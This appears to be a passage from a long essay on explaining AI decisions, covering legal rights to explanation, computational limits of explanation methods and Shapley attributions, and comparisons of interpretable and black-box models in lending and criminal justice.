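These are reasons to want more than a good test record, though they don't show that only understanding would help. A hospital can test the model on its own patients before using it and keep checking the results afterwards. This works better for frequent errors that are noticed quickly than for rare or irreversible ones.

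### Whether machines face a double standard

People are often opaque too. A loan officer may reject an applicant because of a bad feeling and think of a respectable reason later. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems. They consider transparency and explainability important, but worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and therefore hold machines to an unrealistically high standard.

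In a reply, *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent.

The second premise seems weaker. If loan officers and models are equally opaque, perhaps we should expect more of both, and a lender about to replace its officers has an unusually good opportunity to improve on them. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Scale is another reason to be stricter with models, since a flawed model can repeat the same mistake with every applicant, while a prejudiced officer harms only the customers that officer sees.

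On the other hand, an auditor can give a model the same application a thousand times, changing one detail each time. This wouldn't work with a loan officer, who would remember the earlier versions and probably guess the purpose. The model may be harder to understand than the officer but much easier to check for discrimination, so the comparison depends on whether we want understanding itself or the ends Krishnan says it serves, such as detecting discrimination.

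### Reasons owed to the person affected

An audit of two thousand applicants may satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't explain why a lender refused a particular woman a loan. Many people think the lender owes her a reason, whether or not its model is fair on average.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that such a reason must include a justification. Stanford Rewired's *Here’s How to Build Trust in Algorithms* illustrates the view with Loomis, a defendant whom an algorithm classed as high-risk. He should learn both that the algorithm relied on his criminal record and why a criminal record is a suitable basis for predicting further crime, which gives him something to dispute.

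Beisbart and Räz agree that people affected by a decision mainly want it justified, and that a justification doesn't require a full account of how the model works. But they add that giving the reasons for a decision also explains it to some extent.

Babic and colleagues disagree, using a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act, and a *normative reason* is one that justifies the act, whether or not it moved anyone. They think post-hoc explanations are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative reasons at most, and that normative reasons are what we need. They give the example of an American appeal judge, who only checks the trial judge's decision for errors and the stated reasons for soundness, and doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives.

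Giving a good reason for a decision is fine until it differs from the real reason in a way that matters. Suppose a lender's letter cites a woman's two missed payments, which would justify refusing her, but the model approves most people with two missed payments and rejected her because of where she shops. She still has a complaint, even though the letter contains a good reason. Babic and colleagues could answer that their test applies to how a model distributes benefits and harms among everyone, so an unfair pattern would fail it. I think that is right about the model, but to contest her own refusal she needs to know what made the difference in her case.

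### What the EU's highest court requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a person can demand to know about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in such cases to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

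Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

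The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" briefly and clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data the mechanism used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Erasmus and colleagues would count a complete list of weights and inputs as an explanation, but the Court would not consider it one that CK could use.

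The Court also said that the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. It suggested that an Austrian court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The lender's letter about the steady job, in the earlier example, is roughly such a statement, so a company might satisfy the Court without looking inside its model. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not keep a rule that generally put trade secrets first.

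Later Austrian decisions have applied the right and marked some of its limits:

- The privacy group noyb (2025) published a decision finding that a company had violated a man's rights by automatically calculating and passing on his "RiskIndicator", and by failing to give him meaningful, understandable information about the logic.
- One credit agency denied making automated decisions at all. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court held that calculating a score counts as one when other companies rely substantially on it to decide on contracts.
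- Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed in June 2026 that the right depends on an actual automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect. The mere possibility of harm is not enough.
- On the same day it ruled that the macroeconomic statistics a credit bureau feeds into its algorithm are not in themselves personal data, as PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports. It overturned a lower court's order to disclose them.

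Article 86 of the EU's newer AI Act also contains a right to an explanation. A Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice about it in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), one of the questions is whether a consumer can demand an explanation or the algorithm itself. The case was still pending in May 2026, when Adam Leon Smith judged in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that it could not yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

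Dun & Bradstreet's method seems to have been fairly simple, judging from the expert's list of factors, values and intervals. In Burrell's terms, the obstacle was mostly secrecy, and a court can order a company to disclose what it knows. It is less clear what a lender should do if it uses a large neural network and doesn't know which "principles" the network applied. The ruling that complexity is no excuse puts the burden on the lender, which might have to choose a simpler model or give the decision to a person. But legal or philosophical argument can't establish that a short, accurate account of the network's decision exists. That depends on the network and on what mathematics and experiments can reveal about it.

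## Mathematical results on what can be explained

A theorem about explanations needs exact definitions, so each result below concerns a particular kind of explanation and a particular kind of model.

A model with four yes-or-no inputs can show most of the ideas. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for a repaid loan and 1 point each for savings, a steady job and owning a home. It lends to anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant answers yes to all four questions, scores 6 and gets the loan.

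### The smallest set of inputs that settles a decision

The repaid loan alone is enough to fix the output for this applicant, because it brings 3 points whatever the other answers are. A set of inputs whose values fix the output, whatever values the other inputs take, is called a *sufficient reason*. Savings, job and home together are another sufficient reason, since they bring 3 points without the loan. No input can be removed from either set without making it insufficient, but the repaid loan is the smaller set. The smallest sufficient reason is called the *minimum sufficient reason*.

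Researchers often say that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, looked for a precise version of this claim. They called one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question takes fundamentally less computation. They compared linear models, neural networks with hidden layers, and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. All inputs and outputs were yes or no.

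Computer scientists measure how hard a question is by how fast the number of steps needed to answer it grows with the size of the model. In the table below, "easy" means that this number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its cube. The other labels mean that no method is this fast in every case, under the standard assumption that P and NP are different.

- **NP-complete:** somebody who has a solution can prove it quickly, but finding one may take very long.
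- **coNP-complete:** a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but finding one, or making sure that none exists, may take very long.
- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete:** even checking a proposed solution can be a coNP-complete problem.
- **#P-complete:** the question asks how many solutions there are, which can be harder than finding one.

| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
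|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most this size? | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | #P-complete | Easy | #P-complete |

For a linear model, one can rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the decision, then add them in that order until the remaining inputs can't reverse the decision. For the lender's model, this process stops once the repaid loan is added. Decision diagrams have no such ranking, so a search may have to go through an enormous number of sets of inputs. A neural network has just as many sets, and checking even one can be hard.

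The common belief about neural networks therefore holds in three rows. Linear models and networks tie in the last row, but a fast method can approximate the count for a linear model to any desired accuracy, while under standard assumptions no such method exists for networks. Neither linear models nor decision diagrams are better overall.

Networks with a few layers are already hard in this sense, so the table can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues used a finer measure of computational difficulty, and a further assumption about it, to prove that certain networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than similar networks with 36 for the question in the first row.

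They don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one. It measures how hard an explanation is to compute, which may have little to do with how hard it is to read. A linear model with 5,000 inputs counts as easy to interpret even if its smallest sufficient reason contains 2,000 of them.

### Explaining one decision or the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked similar questions about whole models. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of inputs that determines the output for every possible applicant, whatever the other inputs are. For the lender's model, this set must contain all four inputs. Even owning a home, worth only 1 point out of 6, decides the outcome for someone with savings, a job and no repaid loan.

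A single decision can have a huge number of sufficient reasons from which nothing can be dropped. If a model approves anyone who answers yes to at least 10 of 20 questions, and an applicant answers yes to all 20, then any 10 of those answers are a sufficient reason, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. Bassan and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of inputs. A whole model, however, has exactly one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped.

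The simplest way to find a reason is to start with all the inputs and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the rest still suffice. For a single decision, the result depends on the order. If the lender tries removing the repaid loan first, it is left with savings, job and home, but if it tries the loan last, it is left with only the loan. For the whole model, every order leads to the same set.

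Surprisingly, this makes some explanations of whole models easier to compute than explanations of single decisions. For decision diagrams, finding the smallest global sufficient reason is easy, while the local version is NP-complete. For neural networks, the global version is coNP-complete and the local version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is one level harder. Existing software for verifying networks can attempt coNP questions. It would need roughly one run per input feature for the global version, but possibly an exponential number for the local one. For linear models, the global version is harder, since it is coNP-complete while the local one is easy.

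An applicant who wants to understand the decision on their own loan needs the local version. If that decision has 184,756 correct reasons, the lender can choose the one that suits it best, and two applicants who gave identical answers could get letters that state different correct reasons.

### Finding a circuit inside a network

Engineers may want to know which neurons matter, rather than which inputs. A *circuit* is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour when the rest is switched off or replaced. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how much computation it takes to find circuits with various properties, such as minimal size, in networks made of layers of neurons.

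Many of these problems are NP-hard or worse. Limiting the depth of the network or the size of the circuit often doesn't make them easier, and for many versions even finding a guaranteed approximation is intractable. But Adolfi and colleagues also found problems that are easy because their requirements are weaker, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron that can't be removed without breaking it.

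That is easy because each test can halve the range left to search. Suppose a network's 1,000 neurons are put in any order. An empty circuit fails and the whole network works, so at some point in the order, adding one neuron turns failure into success. An engineer can find such a point in about ten tests by trying the first 500 neurons, then the first 250 if those work or the first 750 if they fail, and so on. The neuron found is indispensable to the circuit made up of it and the neurons before it, though that circuit may still include hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

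### What worst cases mean for trained networks

These hardness results cover every network of a given type, including networks that nobody would train. Barceló and colleagues show that a neural network can imitate any logical circuit, so one can be built whose explanation contains the solution to a difficult puzzle. A method that quickly explained every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. Networks trained on loan records might be far easier to explain. The proofs don't show how often training produces a network that is hard to explain, and Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work.

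The theorems rule out a general method that is fast, exact and guaranteed to work on every network. If a company advertises one, it must be relying on some special feature of its networks, and customers should ask what that is. The theorems don't imply that any particular small network is hard to explain. The lender's model, for example, has only 16 possible applicants, so anyone can go through them all.

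Several results from 2026 avoid the difficulty by modifying the problem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) relaxes the definition of a sufficient reason so that the chosen inputs only have to preserve the output with a certain probability, measured over a finite set of records instead of every conceivable input. A polynomial-time method can then find a global reason from which nothing can be dropped, even for a neural network. The problem remains hard for single decisions, even under the relaxed definition.

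*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains an output with a list of inequalities instead of a small set of inputs. In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, the possible inputs fall into regions with flat sides, and the network is a linear function within each, like the six pieces that ARC analysed in its smallest model. Running the network once on an input identifies its region. Removing the redundant boundaries then takes one standard optimisation problem per neuron, and the remaining boundaries are the inequalities that explain why the network gave that output. Explaining why it didn't give the other output requires searching neighbouring regions, and in the worst case the number of steps doubles with each extra neuron.

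This explanation takes little computation to produce, but it may be hard to read because the list of inequalities may be long and the region tiny. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated searches for circuits, with provable guarantees about the results, and distinguishes four meanings of a "minimal" circuit.

### Shapley values

A sufficient reason either includes an input or leaves it out, whereas feature attribution gives each input a number. These numbers are most often *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

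To calculate them for the lender's applicant, start with an imaginary person who answers no to everything. Change the answers to the applicant's own, one at a time, and give the credit to whichever change turns "refuse" into "lend". Then average over every possible order. Four inputs have 24 orders:

- The repaid loan gets the credit unless it comes last, because by then the other three have already brought 3 points. It comes last in 6 orders, so it gets the credit in 18, and its value is 18/24 = 3/4.
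- Savings gets the credit only if it comes third, after job and home in either order, with the loan last. That happens in 2 orders, so its value is 2/24 = 1/12.
- Job and home also get 1/12 each, for the same reason.

The general formula, for *n* inputs, is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's answers. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

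*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that Shapley values are the only attributions that have all four of these properties. They add up to the difference between the model's output and its expected output. Inputs that play the same role get the same value. An input that never affects the output gets zero, although this fails in one variant of the method. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's value is the sum of its values in those two models.

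These properties don't determine how to fill in the inputs outside S, so someone has to choose. The calculation above set them to "no". SHAP, the usual software, generally fills them in from other people's records and averages the outputs. If each of those other answers is equally likely to be yes or no, the average output is 9/16, and the values become 17/64 for the repaid loan and 11/192 for each of the others. For the same model and applicant, the loan is nine times as important as savings under the first choice but less than five times as important under the second.

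*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews serious flaws in the most common choice and proposes an alternative based on sufficient reasons. In the first calculation, a set of this applicant's answers earned the full score of 1 exactly when it was a sufficient reason, so the values 3/4 and 1/12 summarise all the sufficient reasons.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the formula covers 2ⁿ sets of inputs for a model with n inputs. With 30 inputs, that is over a billion sets. No shortcut works for every neural network. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that the problem is #P-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and binary values, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends hardness results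 to several variants of the method and to large collections of decision trees. Software therefore usually estimates the values. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds that provably contain the exact value.

### What attributions can't tell a user

The lender would have approved the application even without the repaid loan, because the other three answers still bring 3 points. No single change would reverse this decision. The applicant might think the repaid loan was necessary, though, because it has by far the largest Shapley value.

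Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is much more general. Their theorem covers any method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline, such as past applicants. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution is what its function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, are both complete and linear.

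Three invented models show how the proof works. Each scores applicants on savings alone, and the score changes linearly between the points in the table. Half of the past applicants had no savings, and half had 10,000.

| Thousands saved | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 − 40 = +10 |
| Model B | 30 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 − 40 = +10 |
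| Model C | 50 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 70 | 50 − 60 = −10 |

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score of past applicants. Suppose an applicant with 5,000 saved wants to know whether saving another thousand would help. It would help under model A and hurt under model B, but both models give savings an attribution of +10. Models A and C score this applicant and anyone with similar savings identically, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on how the model scores people with no savings or with 10,000, which is irrelevant to whether another thousand would help this applicant.

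Any rule that turns an attribution into a verdict of "saving more helps" or "saving more hurts" must treat models A and B alike, because they have the same attribution. If the rule outputs "hurts" with probability *h*, it is right about B with probability *h* and right about A with probability 1 − *h*. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The theorem shows that such a pair of models exists for every attribution and every two kinds of local behaviour, so in the worst case no rule can do better than guessing.

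The theorem assumes that the input varies over a range, that part of the baseline lies away from the applicant, and that the type of model is flexible enough to include bent lines like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The attributions are informative for linear models, which don't meet it.

This is another worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that models like A and B are rare among trained models. First, they show that for a family of very simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* chosen at random, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions. Second, they trained networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of the tests.

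People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unjustified. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that the rules had no effect on the trial's survival measure, although even a value of zero doesn't imply this in general.

For very small changes, the model's slope at the applicant's own position, +1 for model A and −1 for model B, gives the right answer. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and one wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Under their formula, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, so five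 trials would find it more than 90% of the time.

The number of runs needed rises quickly when several inputs have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs. If the chance per trial keeps shrinking at the same rate, twenty inputs would take about 200 million. So a lender can answer an applicant's question about savings reliably with few runs, but nobody can test every combination of pixels in an X-ray this way.

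Attribution can also fail on much simpler models if the inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves this for functions with one group of correlated inputs, and shows that giving the whole group a single number can work when giving each input its own number doesn't.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable between models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose a lender records both monthly and yearly income. One training run may put all the weight on the monthly figure and another all of it on the yearly figure, and the two models will make identical decisions. A faithful ranking puts monthly income first for one model and yearly income first for the other. A ranking that is the same for both must either be unfaithful to at least one model or leave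 the two inputs tied. The paper's solution is to average attributions over several models and accept the ties.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Looking inside a network does not necessarily settle which explanation is right. The small lending network described earlier has two hidden neurons with plain names, "has savings and a job" and "has a job and a repaid loan". If we add an exact copy of the savings neuron and let the network lend when any of the three neurons is active, all eight decisions stay the same.

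An engineer looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces those decisions will find two. Each contains the repaid-loan neuron and a different savings neuron. Both circuits pass the test perfectly, so the engineer can't use it to choose between the savings neurons.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem in small networks that compute logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. To explain a network, researchers generally either find a circuit and then work out what it computes, or start with a possible algorithm and look for places in the network that could be carrying it out. Two different algorithms can give the same answer in every case. For example, "a job, and either savings or a repaid loan" always gives the same answer as "savings and a job, or a job and a repaid loan".

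Neither approach gave a unique explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could match the same network, and the same algorithm could match it in different places. The networks were tiny, so the experiments don't establish how many explanations a large trained network has. They do show that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests, even when researchers can check every alternative.

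*Causal abstraction* is the test for whether an algorithm matches a network. It pairs each step of the algorithm with part of the network and requires that changing the part has the same effect as changing the step. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but, citing Méloux and colleagues, argues that other theory must complement it. It also objects that the test is all or nothing, while explanations can be partly right.

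Extra assumptions can reduce the number of candidate explanations. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves *identifiability* theorems, which give conditions for recovering a simplified causal graph and its mechanisms. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers who work on real networks often leave such conditions unstated and should disclose them. For instance, researchers who change activations to find a circuit may be assuming that the circuit includes every route by which the input affects the output, and that their changes don't activate a backup mechanism.

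Whether having several explanations matters depends on what people use them for. Either circuit in the enlarged lending network predicts every decision correctly, so an auditor who only needs predictions can use either one. But suppose an engineer wants the network to stop lending on the basis of savings and a job, and disables the savings neuron in the circuit they found. The copy takes over, and the decisions stay the same.

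## Comparisons of simple and complex models on the same task

Because neural networks are hard to explain, a lender could decide to train only models that people can understand. To find out whether this would reduce accuracy, researchers train simple and complex models on the same records, then test both on records not used in training.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Rudin calls the widely assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns have plain meanings, such as age or number of missed payments.

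Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes, meaning simpler models that imitate the original, "must be wrong". If an explanation imitated the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which those are. Even an explanation that agrees closely with the original can mislead people about how the original works. For example, a model that relies on race might imitate a reoffending score quite well even if the score uses only age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both.

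The programmer's rule perfectly imitates the small lending network, so the lender might as well replace the network with it. But not every post-hoc explanation imitates the whole model. The lender's letter about the steady job, for example, is exactly true of one applicant but doesn't replace the network.

### Three rules against a reoffending score

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and needs more than 130 pieces of information. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) compared COMPAS with short lists of rules. The paper used the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years.

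Their program, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

(share of training records it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training records, or about 31 people. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards any opening that provably can't lead to a better list than the best one so far. After about a minute it has the best list and a proof that no other list made from the same conditions scores better. Rudin prints one of these lists in full:

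1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending. The results varied by nearly two points from one part to another, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that the rule lists are more accurate. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, and several other methods did no better.

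The comparison with COMPAS is mostly about secrecy rather than complexity. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The random forests are a better test of complexity, but they had only 13 yes-or-no facts about each person. All the methods were wrong about a third of the time, so perhaps nobody can predict reoffending well from such records.

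The rule lists aren't obviously fairer than COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues found that both wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. A reader of the rule list can at least see a likely reason. The list counts prior offences, and black defendants in these records averaged 4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers incorrectly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

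### The credit challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a line of credit secured on their home, and to explain the predictions. It supplied about 10,000 cases with 23 inputs each. A team that included Rudin built a model that people could read, although FICO hadn't asked for one, and won an award for it.

The model in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sorts its inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small scoring table for each group gives a probability of default, and a weighted sum of the ten probabilities gives the final risk. One group contains a single input, the "external risk estimate", on which lower values indicate higher risk. The model adds 0.782 points if the estimate is below 64, 0.748 if it is below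 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81, then subtracts 1.094. An applicant with an estimate of 72 gets 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269 points. An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799 after the subtraction.

Chen and colleagues tested other models both on the original inputs and on inputs they had cut into ranges like these:

| Model | Original inputs | Inputs cut into ranges |
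|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten groups | – | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Single decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network, 2 layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, 8 layers | 67.4% | 72.2% |

The readable model ranked first, but its lead over XGBoost and the smaller network is well within the variation between test samples. For several models, the form of the inputs mattered more than the choice of model. Dividing the inputs into ranges improved the two-layer network by 4.7 points.

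A team that proposes a new model may put less effort into the rival models, so a figure from outside the team is useful here. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) puts the best accuracy of any model on these data at around 74%. Its own entry, which had two rules with three conditions each, reached 72%.

These models are simple, but one of their inputs, the external risk estimate, is itself a score that somebody else calculated from other signs of risk. A reader can see exactly how many points it adds but not what went into it. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) removed it because it made explanations more opaque, and a simple set of rules trained on the remaining inputs still reached 71%. The score therefore seems to have added little here, though such a score could easily carry most of the information in another lender's data.

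### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

The *Rashomon set* for a dataset contains every model that performs nearly as well as the best one, for instance within one percentage point. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that this set is often large, and that a large set probably contains a simple model.

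Suppose a lender has equal numbers of eight kinds of applicant, and knows what share of each kind repays:

| Savings | Job | Repaid loan | Share who repay | Best rule | Job-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 52% | lend | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 48% | refuse | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | lend | lend |
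| 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% | lend | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% | lend | lend |

The best rule uses all three inputs and is correct for 71.75% of applicants. The job-only rule ignores two inputs and is correct for 70.75%. The two rules differ in only two rows, where either answer is right about half the time. If every kind of applicant either always or never repaid, and the best rule stayed the same, it would always be right and the job-only rule would be right only 75% of the time.

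A real lender also has to estimate these shares from its records. If it has 100 past applicants of the kind that repays 52% of the time, there is almost a one-in-three chance that fewer than half of them repaid. The "best" rule it learned would then give the wrong answer for that row.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) summarises proofs of a more general version of the argument. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models do worse on new data, so people have to choose from simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough to include everything close to some complicated curve, it will also include smoother curves. The argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple functions can come close to the good complicated ones.

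Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complicated. Rudin replies that he was thinking of linear models and of decision trees built by a method from 1984, which doesn't search for the best tree. Rudin also counts as simple any better-optimised tree that fits on a page, and additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

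So the two partly disagree about what counts as simple. Someone who accepts only linear models will find a trade-off more often.

Rudin said in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that several results now show why simple models do as well as complex ones on noisy data "under very general conditions". Those results don't establish how large the Rashomon set (the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is for a particular lender's records, and finding a simple model in that set can be computationally hard.

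Rudin also described early work on New York's power grid, where a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. Engineers could read the simple models that replaced it, which helped them point out errors in the data. After the team fixed these errors, the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes. Comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out this benefit, although one project can't show how common it is.

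### Larger comparisons on tables of data

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected 143 papers in which both kinds of model were used, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, but their advantage shrank over time.

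Benchmarks that run many methods on the same datasets are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025) gives each method an Elo rating, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The top method, a neural network, scored 1569. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs, scored 1292, and linear models scored 919. These ratings predict that the top method would beat EBM on about 83% of datasets.

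Large models for tables, pre-trained on many other tables, have since taken the top places. The lender gives such a model its past records together with a new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard that covers 142 datasets. On the 44 where the task is to predict a quantity rather than a category, the leading pre-trained model won 87% of its match-ups with other methods, while the best linear entry won 17%.

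Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks hadn't "made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that they couldn't. The leaderboard makes this hard to defend for tabular data in general. But it counts a win the same whether the margin is large or tiny, and Rudin's main claim is that the margins are small. *TabArena* also measures these margins. On average, the error of the best method on each dataset was 14.4% lower than EBM's and 30.6% lower than that of linear models. The reduction relative to EBM would take an error of 20 to about 17, which might matter a good deal to a lender.

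The gap has probably grown. For CatBoost, a popular method based on trees, the figure was 7.6% in 2025, but *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives 16.1%.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On one set of breast cancer records, a pre-trained model scored 0.886 and logistic regression 0.852. Both scored a perfect 1.000 on a wine dataset, and on a third dataset logistic regression scored 1.000 and the pre-trained model 0.976. A lender can't tell from these results how the two models would compare on its own records.

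Rudin has proposed that companies introducing black-box models be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems sensible, since the accuracy of interpretable methods relative to black boxes varies so much between tasks. Companies may not volunteer this information, because a customer who has a model as simple as three rules on a card has little reason to keep paying for predictions.

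### Additive models that are hard to read

Some additive models do well in recent tests. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories.

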